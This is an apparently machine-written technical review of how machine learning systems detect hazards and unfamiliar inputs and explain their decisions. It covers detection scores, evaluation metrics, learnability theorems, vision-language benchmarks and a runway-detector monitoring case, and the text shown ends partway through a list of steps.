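# How machine learning systems detect hazardous situations and explain their decisions to users

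## Hazards, unfamiliar inputs and explanations: the basic concepts

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples. To build a program that tells cats from dogs, an engineer collects labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels. Such models now read chest X-rays, score loan applications, find runways in camera images, help to steer cars and answer questions in ordinary language. Where a mistake can hurt somebody, the system must also detect signs of danger, including signs that its own output is probably wrong, and give the people who depend on it reasons they can understand and check.

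Explanation is the older of the two concerns. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could show which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis, because people had written those rules by hand. Neural networks, the layered models behind most current systems, contain no such rules. In the late 2010s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme named Explainable AI (XAI), which aimed to produce models that a human operator could follow without a large loss of performance, and the field adopted the name. Detection entered the safety literature when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) described what can go wrong when the data in use differ from the training data. Its example was a cleaning robot. Harsh materials that work well on factory floors can do a lot of harm in an office, and if the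 office has pets, the robot may try to wash them with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model that often performs well on new data and also detects when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Shortly afterwards, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a classifier's own confidence as a simple baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and many rival methods followed.

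### Danger, unfamiliarity and error

A detector may have to identify a danger in the world, an input unlike the training data, or a likely model error. Engineers often use one of these as a proxy for another, so it matters how much they overlap.

A hazard is a state of the world or of the system that can lead to harm if nobody acts. A flooded road is a hazard for any car, whatever software it runs. If the training data contained thousands of photographs of floods, the input is familiar and the model may easily recognise the flood, but the road is still dangerous.

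An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. Sometimes only the conditions have changed, as when a model trained on daytime photographs has to work at night, but the input can also show something new, for which a classifier with a fixed list of answers has no right answer. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. They point out that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe, and the sign may well be harmless. However, the safety case, the documented argument that the car is acceptably safe, was based on other conditions and no longer covers what the car does.

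A network's errors do not always coincide with unfamiliar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes such as cat, truck and frog. The network gets 93.7% of ordinary test pictures right. Doubling the brightness lowers its accuracy to 80.4%, and quadrupling it lowers accuracy to 37.9%. Yet the network still recognises one cat at the strongest setting, while it misclassifies an unaltered frog. It is also hard to say how much brightening makes a picture unfamiliar, since the network still gets four out of five right at double brightness.

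They then asked how many of the network's errors a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. They could simulate such a detector because they knew which test pictures were unfamiliar. In the tests with new classes, it typically missed more than 7% of the errors, because those errors occurred on familiar pictures. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered or deliberately manipulated images.

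Even the 7% may make the detector look better than it is, because the figure depends on how many unfamiliar pictures the tester mixes in. If accuracy is again 93.7% and 1 picture in 100 shows a new class, then among 10,000 pictures the network makes 100 unavoidable errors on the new classes and about 624 on the familiar ones. The flawless detector catches 100 of these 724 errors, or 14%.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, and that most existing OOD methods can serve this purpose unchanged. That seems right for measuring how well a monitor works. But the safety-case argument is still a reason to care about unfamiliar inputs even when the system handles them correctly, because a correct answer is partly luck if nobody planned for the input or tested the system on anything like it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical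 Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) accordingly keeps both kinds of monitor and adds a check on the system's stated operating conditions.

People also often confuse a model's uncertainty about a label with the unfamiliarity of the input. A model can be unsure how to label a familiar kind of input, such as a blurred picture that could be a cat or a dog, and it can be sure of its label for a wholly new one. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-dog classifier that is shown an aeroplane. If the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence.

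### Score, threshold and reaction

Most detectors work the same way, whatever they are designed to detect. They compute a number, called the score, from the input, the model's internal values or its output, and compare it with a threshold. If the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the system reacts. Whoever chooses the threshold faces a trade-off, because a stricter setting catches more hazards but also raises more false alarms.

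Research has concentrated on the score. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field, observe that most studies stop once the monitor has raised a flag, and leave open what the machine should do next. The options are less comfortable than they sound:

- The system can switch to a simpler controller that does without the suspect component. For a vehicle that depends on cameras this is hard to arrange, since a simple controller also needs to know where things are.
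- It can hand over to a person, which is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction.
- It can stop. Emergency braking is a poor answer on a motorway.
- It can try again with a backup sensor or a higher resolution, or fall back on a coarser answer, such as "vehicle" when it cannot separate car from truck.

A program that reads scans or answers questions can usually abstain, which means that it declines to answer and passes the case to a person.

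### How to measure a detector

Detectors are evaluated on cases known to be hazardous or harmless. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of hazardous cases that set off the alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off. Both rates change with the alarm threshold, and the ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under that curve, AUROC, equals the chance that a random hazardous case scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

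AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all possible thresholds, but a product runs at only one. Many studies therefore also report the false positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm when the threshold is set so that 95% of hazards do. A lower rate is better. Ferreira and colleagues reverse this measure and report the share of invalid inputs that a monitor detects when it accepts 95% of valid ones. The two are easy to confuse. Hodge and colleagues want safety requirements to specify a false positive rate at a given detection rate, because a demand for "a robust OOD detector" doesn't give developers a measurable target.

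None of these numbers answers the question that the person who hears the alarm will ask, namely how likely it is to be right. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, and it depends on how common the hazard is. Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 is hazardous, and that the detector catches 95% of the hazards with a false positive rate of 5%. Over 100,000 cases this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
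|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No hazard | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Of 5,090 alarms, 95 are correct, which is 1.9%. In general, with $p$ for the share of hazardous cases, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot p}{\text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p)}.$$

If half of all cases were hazardous, the same detector's alarms would be right 95% of the time. If only 1 in 1,000 were hazardous, its false positive rate would have to drop from 5% to just under 0.1% for even half of its alarms to be right. A laboratory test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless cases is therefore a poor guide to how the alarm will perform in use. AUROC does not help, because it ignores the proportion of hazardous cases. Ferreira and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall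 curve when the numbers are very unequal. Plain accuracy is even less useful than AUROC, since a device that never raises an alarm would be right in 99.9% of the cases in the table.

Whether 53 false alarms for each correct one are too many depends on what each alarm triggers. That ratio may be acceptable if a clerk looks at a picture a second time, but if a vehicle brakes fully in traffic, the false alarms could easily do more harm than the hazard.

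When a system presents its score as a probability, calibration also matters. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases to which it assigns 80% turn out as predicted. Calibration is different from the ability to tell cases apart. A forecast that assigns every case in the table a hazard probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but useless as an alarm. Halving every score of a good detector ruins its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged. Most classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns the raw class scores, or logits, into numbers that sum to one. These numbers look like probabilities, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that they are often overconfident. Good calibration on familiar data also does not carry over to unfamiliar data. Amodei and colleagues mention speech recognisers trained on clean recordings that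 did very poorly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their mistakes.

### Kinds of explanation

Every measurement above requires someone to have already decided what counts as a hazard or an error. For complex tasks, nobody can list every hazard and error, and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that this incompleteness creates the need for explanations. They distinguish it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. They cannot do the same for accident scenarios that nobody thought of, or for a notion of fairness in lending that is too abstract to write into a program. If people can see the reasons behind an output, they may notice what the specification left out. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations where errors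 have minor consequences or where long use has already established that a system works, and they give sorting mail by postal code as an example.

An explanation can be local, covering one decision (such as why an applicant was refused a loan), or global, covering the patterns the model follows in general. A local explanation suits a person who wants a justification, but someone who suspects bias across thousands of decisions needs a global one.

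An explanation can be built into a model or produced post hoc. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the state of explainability research, reserve the word "interpretable" for models whose decision logic is explicit by design and small enough for a person to understand, such as a short list of rules. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied afterwards to a model that nobody can read directly. One common type scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. Nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model, so post hoc methods are often the only option for these models.

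What an explanation should include also depends on who will read it. An applicant wants to know whether the reasons were fair and what would change the result. A nurse or plant operator has to understand the explanation quickly. An investigator examining an accident or a complaint of discrimination can spend hours on it, and may want detail that would only slow the operator down.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

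An explanation is faithful if it matches what drove the model's output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. A 2017 image classifier had learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on horse pictures. Most people would have accepted an explanation that cited the mane and legs, even though it was false. A faithful explanation would have cited the tag, which would have looked absurd but exposed the fault. Moshkovitz and colleagues regard faithfulness as necessary in most cases but not sufficient, since a correct explanation can still be too coarse to be useful.

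How, then, should anyone test an explanation? Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels:

- Experts do the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanations, and the researcher counts whether they find more errors. A good baseline is how much an explanation written by another human helps. This is the most expensive kind of test and gives the strongest evidence.
- Ordinary people do a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the explanation and the input, or say what would have to change in the input for the output to change.
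- A computer calculates a metric, such as how few features the explanation uses, and no people take part. This makes most sense after experiments with people have shown that the metric tracks something they need.

The tasks on the second level share a label but test different things. People who choose the better of two explanations mostly judge how plausible each one is. To predict the model's output, they need an explanation that contains some real information about the model.

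Researchers test explanations far more often without people than with them. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 56% as claiming to test faithfulness and 11% as including a user study. These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 44.1% had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, a check that would have favoured the wrong explanation in the horse example. In the same survey, 23.5% had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it.

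## An image classifier shown something it was never trained on

If a classifier can only answer airplane, cat or truck and the picture shows a dog, the only useful response is to flag the picture. Most research on OOD detection studies this situation. It is simpler than hazards on a road or in a hospital, because the only possible problem is a new class and researchers know exactly which pictures a detector should flag. Researchers still disagree about whether the usual methods can work at all.

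### The standard test

Researchers train a classifier on one collection of pictures, then run the detector on a mix of test pictures from the same classes and pictures from other classes. Besides AUROC, they usually report FPR95, the false positive rate when 95% of positive cases are detected. Papers on this test count the familiar pictures as positive, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar pictures wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

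OpenOOD, a benchmark first released in 2022, lets researchers compare detection methods on the same classifiers and pictures. It sorts the unfamiliar pictures into near and far sets. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which show other animals and everyday objects. The far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. Each detector gets an average AUROC and an average FPR95 for the near sets and for the far sets. Many detectors have adjustable settings, and OpenOOD lets developers tune them on a separate batch of unfamiliar pictures, which may not be available for a deployed system.

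*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data and groups them by what each method requires of the model. Some compute a score from a trained classifier, some change the classifier's training, and newer ones build on large pretrained models.

### Scores from the output

A classifier turns a picture $x$ into features $h(x)$, a list of typically a few hundred numbers in its second-to-last layer. Its last layer combines the features into one logit $f_k(x)$ for each of $K$ classes. The formula for softmax is

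$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The simplest score is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k p_k(x)$.

ODIN, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes two changes to the baseline. It first divides all logits by a temperature $T$:

$$p_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)/T}}.$$

At a high temperature, such as 1,000, every probability is close to $1/K$, and the top one is approximately $\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max} - \bar f}{T}\right)$, where $\bar f$ is the average logit. The score then depends on how far the top logit stands above the average of all classes, whereas ordinary softmax depends mostly on the gap to the runner-up. ODIN next shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability, and scores the altered picture:

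$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x;T)\right).$$

The top probability tends to rise more for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones, which pulls the two groups further apart.

Softmax discards some information before either of these scores can use it. Suppose a classifier gives one picture the logits (10, 5, 5) and another the logits (5, 0, 0). Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and these are the same, so the top probability is $1/(1+2e^{-5}) = 0.987$ for both. Dividing by a temperature leaves them tied as well. But the second picture produced much weaker evidence for every class. The energy score, from Liu and colleagues in 2020, keeps this information:

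$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}.$$

The energies are -10.01 and -5.01, and the less familiar picture has the higher energy. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is nearly the negative of the maximum logit, and some researchers use the maximum logit directly. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit performs about as well as the softmax baseline, but on ImageNet, the standard large photograph collection, with 1,000 classes, it can do substantially better.

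### Scores from the features

A detector can also skip the output and check whether the features look like those of the training pictures. For the Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, an engineer runs the training pictures through the finished network and computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$. The engineer also computes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary around these averages and which of them vary together. A new picture gets the score

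$$S(x) = -\min_{c}\,(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c),$$

that is, minus the squared distance to the closest class average. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ puts the distance in proportion to the normal variation. If one feature typically varies by 10 and another by 1, and they vary independently, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the former and 25 in the latter.

The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a single bell-shaped cloud. Sun and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2022. Their method scales every feature vector to length one, $z = h/\lVert h \rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training picture:

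$$S(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

When $k$ is larger than one, a single odd training picture cannot make a strange input look familiar. The system has to store the features of all the training pictures, or of a sample of them, and search through them each time it receives a new input.

### Ensembles and sample outliers

An ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random values and learn from the same data. The hope is that the data force them to agree on familiar pictures and leave them free to disagree elsewhere. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the entropy of the ensemble's average splits into two parts:

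$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{average doubt of the members}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement between them}}.$$

If two networks that separate cats from dogs both give 50% to each class, the total uncertainty is 0.693, all of it doubt. If one gives 99% to cat and the other gives 99% to dog, the average is still 50-50 and the total is still 0.693, but 0.056 of it is doubt and 0.637 is disagreement. A detector that uses disagreement flags the second case but not the first, where the picture may just be blurred.

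Outlier exposure, from Hendrycks and colleagues in 2018, changes the training. The developer collects sample outliers, pictures that belong to none of the classes, and adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'), u).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. The network learns to classify the familiar images and to spread its probability evenly over the classes for the outliers. After training, the maximum softmax probability serves as the detector.

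### Matching pictures to words

CLIP and similar vision-language models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures. One encoder turns pictures into vectors, another does the same for text, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together. To classify pets, a user only has to write a text such as "a photo of a beagle" for each breed, and the model picks the text whose vector is most similar to the picture's. A method called MCM applies softmax to these similarities and flags pictures whose best match is weak.

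A user can also add names of things that are not on the list. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, get such names from a chat model that accepts pictures. For unfamiliar classes that resemble the familiar ones, they show it a typical picture of each class. For remote ones, showing familiar pictures backfired, because the suggestions stayed too close to them. So they ask for a remote class in words, have an image generator draw it, and show that drawing to the chat model to get a better name. With $K$ familiar names, $L$ invented ones and $s_i(x)$ for the similarity between the picture and name $i$, the score is

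$$S(x) = \max_{i \le K} \frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+L} e^{s_j(x)}} - 0.25 \cdot \max_{K < i \le K+L} \frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+L} e^{s_j(x)}}.$$

The tests used birds, cars, food and pets as the familiar collections, and scenery, textures and wildlife as the unfamiliar pictures. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, MCM also accepted an average of 5.84% of the unfamiliar ones. Adding twelve invented names per class reduced this to 1.43%. Using the largest raw similarity, with no softmax or invented names, reduced it to 1.59% and did slightly better than the invented names on birds and pets. Most of the improvement over MCM therefore doesn't require the chat model or the image generator, at least for pictures this different from the familiar ones.

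### No score wins everywhere

The ranking of the scores changes from one network to the next. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on classifiers for four small or medium-sized image collections. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch with three training methods. They also took a vision transformer, a newer type of network, that was already trained on other pictures and fine-tuned it. They sorted the unfamiliar pictures into three groups, rather than two, by their distance from the familiar ones in CLIP's vector space. For each combination, they used a statistical test to look for the group of leading scores that did not differ significantly.

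| | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar classes | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent winner |
| Middle | Energy; similarity to class averages; distance to class boundaries | Reconstruction error of the features |
| Far | Similarity to class averages; distance to class boundaries; nearest neighbours | Mainly the part of the features that lies outside the training data's main directions |

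The training method also affected how the detectors ranked. One of the three methods, which lets the network "bet" on its own answers, moved the Mahalanobis score into the leading group for far pictures. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a study that tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks that differed only in their training recipe. No detector was best for all recipes.

Their explanation is based on neural collapse, which often occurs late in training. The features of each class contract towards the class average, and the averages line up with the weights of the last layer. Neural collapse was strong in VGG-13 and weak in the transformers. Distance from a class's centre is a good sign of unfamiliarity when the features of that class form a tight cluster. Otherwise, other scores work better.

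If so, an engineer could measure the geometry of a new network and choose a detector without any unfamiliar pictures. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried this by learning from VGG-13 which geometry favours which scores, then drawing up a shortlist of scores for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks. The shortlists' loss relative to the best possible choice was 55% to 80% smaller than that of the strongest single score. This overstates the benefit in practice, because the calculation uses the best score on each shortlist of about 8 out of 22, and an engineer would not know which one that was. Random shortlists of the same size achieved more than half of the improvement at every distance. On ImageNet networks and on transformers, the shortlists based on geometry did about as well as random ones.

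### Do these scores measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues think that better scores will not solve the problem. In their view, training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn what sets them apart from anything else, so its features and outputs cannot supply that information.

A network trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test pictures correctly. It was then shown dogs. The network needs to recognize fur and ears to tell a cat from a truck, but its task doesn't require it to tell a cat from a dog, and the dogs' features almost exactly matched the cats'. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. No other score computed from these features can do much better, including scores based on the logits, which the network computes from the same features.

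Li and colleagues tested how well the features of ImageNet classifiers separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. They built an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of both, which is an advantage no real detector has. The oracle still made errors on the difficult sets, and they call these errors irreducible. With the largest model they tested, pretrained on pictures from across the internet, one minus the oracle's AUROC was still above 5% on a set of near classes. "Irreducible" is somewhat too strong, because the oracle could only draw straight boundaries and a curved one might separate more. The error is also strikingly small. The best existing detector did clearly worse than the oracle, so the features of large models contain much of the useful information, but detectors fail to use it.

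Methods for detecting unfamiliar pictures can fail because the directions in feature space that distinguish those pictures aren't known in advance. The space has hundreds of dimensions, and only a few directions separate any given set of unfamiliar pictures from the familiar ones. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar pictures to find those directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked for one set made detection worse on others.

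Scores based on the output also confuse doubt about the label with unfamiliarity. An ImageNet picture that shows several objects is familiar but makes the network's output uncertain, and in tests, output-based scores separated such pictures from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class, produced as much confidence as familiar pictures. Across 14 networks, more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures on average were accepted as familiar when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar pictures.

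Li and colleagues went through the remedies that other researchers have proposed:

- *Combine features and output.* This helped with some networks and some picture sets and not with others. It cannot help where the features overlap, as with the cats and dogs.
- *Use ensembles or other measures of model uncertainty.* With unlimited training data this uncertainty would vanish, although unfamiliar pictures would still exist. In a test with three classes, detection became worse as the training data grew. That test modelled uncertainty only in the last layer, so it leaves open how soon the effect would appear in an ensemble of whole networks.
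- *Train on sample outliers.* This improved the detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the sample outliers. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions, because the network had learned to be unsure about too much.
- *Add a class for "anything else".* A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, flagged bottles and cans. It missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

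Another remedy is to drop the classifier and model the familiar data directly, so that the detector can flag whatever is improbable. Li and colleagues show that even a perfect model of the familiar data can be a worse detector than a crude rule. In their one-dimensional example, the familiar data follow a bell curve centered on 0 and the unfamiliar data follow one centered on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The perfect model flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 0.855, while a rule that simply flags the highest values reaches 0.921.

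Detectors work well on many benchmarks, as the results with pets and scenery show. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' argument, because a classifier may happen to learn features that also separate remote classes. Their claim that detectors cannot find the relevant directions in advance is harder to defend in full. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the directions in which the training features vary most, which requires no unfamiliar data. On convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, although the improved score still did not reach the leading group.

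Another reply starts from Guérin and colleagues' view that engineers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. Softmax-based scores were the best at finding errors on familiar classes for both types of network. So the argument is strongest where somebody relies on a small classifier to notice new classes that resemble the old ones, which developers should not expect any of these scores to do. Li and colleagues also make a practical point that the replies do not address. Developers often want a model to cope with a new hospital's scanner or a noisy camera, so they design networks to keep such changes from affecting the output. That makes the output a poor place to look for signs of those changes.

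### What the theorems prove

In the one-dimensional example, the crude rule did better only because the unfamiliar data lay to the right. If they had been around -2, its AUROC would have been 0.079. The best detector depends on data that nobody has during training. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out the consequences in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

Detection counts as learnable if some training procedure, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as one likes to the best available detector for every pair of a familiar and an unfamiliar source within a stated family of pairs. Ordinary classification has guarantees of this kind that hold for any source of data, but detection has no guarantee that general. Suppose that none of the training pictures shows a white cat. White cats might belong to the familiar source and merely be rare, or they might come only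 from the unfamiliar one. The training pictures can be identical in both cases, so the procedure produces the same detector, which is wrong about white cats in one of them.

Fang and colleagues prove that no procedure succeeds for all pairs of sources when the two may overlap, meaning that the same picture can come from either. Ruling out overlap is not enough in general. For detectors made of standard fully connected networks, a procedure can succeed on all pairs without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so the result offers no practical assurance.

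Detection becomes possible when the pairs of familiar and unfamiliar sources are restricted. If there are only finitely many familiar sources, detection is possible exactly when a single rule does well against every unfamiliar source that could accompany the same familiar data. In practice this favours unfamiliar pictures that clearly differ in both content and style, which matches the better results on far sets. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector.

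Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that part of this pessimism came from the usual definition of learnability. That definition, which they call uniform learnability, requires a number of examples, set in advance, that is enough whatever the sources are. Under non-uniform learnability, the procedure must still stop and succeed, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the data it receives.

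| Assumption about the two sources | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and one source has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
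| As in the row above, and the familiar source has a density | Yes | No, even if the region has a limited size |

Where detection is learnable, they also supply a procedure that accepts an input only if no unfamiliar source consistent with the training examples could have produced it. With a gap of τ, this means accepting everything within distance τ of some training example, which is a nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$. This also explains the table's condition on size. If the familiar region has a limited size, a fixed number of balls with radius τ covers it, and one can calculate how many examples are needed so that at least one will probably land in each ball that matters. An unlimited region might have another piece further out than any of the examples.

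The refinement therefore turns several impossibility results into positive ones and gives a reason why practical detectors succeed where the data have a gap. However, an engineer cannot use it to determine whether the gap exists, and there was no gap between cats and dogs in the feature space of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. The number of balls grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and feature spaces have hundreds of them. Garov and Chaudhuri also made the result for sources without overlap more pessimistic by proving that the first row of the table holds even when the detector may be any rule, which disproved a conjecture from the earlier work.

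### Models with no fixed list of classes

Large vision-language models are trained on such a wide range of pictures and captions that nobody can list their classes, and the companies behind many of these models do not publish the training data. Two benchmarks from 2026 therefore define a picture's unfamiliarity by how poorly it matches the words for what it shows. Both test whether models recognise unusual things, but not whether a model would notice when it had failed to.

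*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests ten chat models on ordinary photographs and street scenes in which people had already labelled the objects. It uses labelled objects that CLIP or a similar model, BLIP-2, matched poorly to their names, mostly common things in an odd form or in the background. An object counts as hard if both models matched it poorly, and as simple if only one did. Each chat model was asked whether the picture contained the object and, separately, whether it did not, so always answering yes scores no better than guessing, which gives 50%.

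GPT-4o answered 91.95% of the questions correctly for ordinary objects, 73.37% for simple cases and 65.13% for hard ones. Google's Gemini scored 91.12%, 71.78% and 63.54%. The share of present objects that GPT-4o detected fell from 95.68% to 71.00%, which would be a serious weakness in a car. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's score on hard cases to 73.45% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects to 78.13%. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, so these percentages may not reflect how well current systems perform.

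In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 CLIP-type models on OODConceptBench, which pairs about 30,000 pictures with 560 phrases for recent, fictional, culturally specific and other unusual subjects. A model counted as recognising a picture if the picture's similarity to the right phrase exceeded a threshold. They used conformal prediction to set each model's threshold so that at most about 5% of ordinary background pictures would exceed it for any phrase. The best model recognised 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of a harder subset.

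Part of that drop is due to how the harder subset was chosen, because it consists of pictures that one CLIP model had matched poorly to their phrases. But recognition was lower on the subset for all 37 models, so it is not hard only for the model used to select it. Luo and colleagues also report that newer models are not reliably better. The average on the harder subset was 51.4% for 2024 models and 52.4% for 2025 models. This is weak evidence about progress, since all four 2025 models are variants of SigLIP2.

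They also ran a conventional detection test on the same pictures, with breeds of cats and dogs as the familiar classes. The AUROC was 0.83, and at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures, the detector also accepted about 65% of the unfamiliar ones. In the tests by Xu and colleagues with the same collection of pets, MCM accepted only 6% of the scenery, textures and wildlife. The two tests may also differ in model and score, but the size of the gap suggests that a detector's measured performance can depend heavily on the choice of unfamiliar pictures.

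## A runway detector watched by three kinds of monitor

An aircraft that lands by camera can face problems other than a new class of object. It may be in the wrong place even though the image looks ordinary, or the network may give a wrong answer even though the place and the image are both fine. Dario and colleagues built a separate monitor for each of these three problems around a single network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The network draws a rectangle around the runway, and a later step calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's location in the image. A badly placed rectangle can therefore give a wrong position shortly before touchdown.

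### Place, picture and network

The operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares readings from position and motion sensors with set limits, and does not use the image. The ODD is the set of stated conditions in which a system is designed to work, a concept that aviation took from automated driving. Here the runway must have its usual markings and be fully visible, the landing must take place in clear daylight without fog or rain, and the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and 4° to either side, with a descent path between 2.2° and 3.8° and limits on roll, pitch and yaw. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can verify and certify them. However, the experiment's monitor checks only the cone, since the data set contains no weather records.

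Dario and colleagues use the term OOD monitor only for monitors that check the input alone. Theirs adapts a method from *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). It computes four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme relative to the training images, for example in the outermost 1% of their distribution.

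An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor uses the internal values or output that the network computes from an image. By this definition, most of the scores for unfamiliar images, including softmax, energy and Mahalanobis, are OMS monitors, although their inventors presented them as OOD detectors. They get the new name because an odd internal value can come from a strange image or from the network's error on an ordinary one, and an engineer cannot determine which from the value alone. Other OMS monitors check the output for consistency, such as whether an object vanishes between video frames.

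Three invented images show how the monitors can come apart:

- A sharp daylight image comes from an aircraft 6° to the side of the runway. The image has normal brightness and the network responds to it normally, so only the position data reveal that the aircraft has left the cone.
- The aircraft is inside the cone, but a faulty camera sensor covers the image with speckle. If the network's internal values happen to stay in their usual ranges, only the amount of edges gives the fault away.
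- Position and image are both normal, but the network draws its rectangle around a straight road next to the runway. An OMS monitor can catch this if the road produces internal values that no correct detection produced in training.

### Recording the range of each neuron

The OMS monitor in the experiment belongs to a family that Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) introduced in *Outside the Box*. For an image classifier, it works as follows:

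1. Run the training images through the finished network and keep the ones it classifies correctly.
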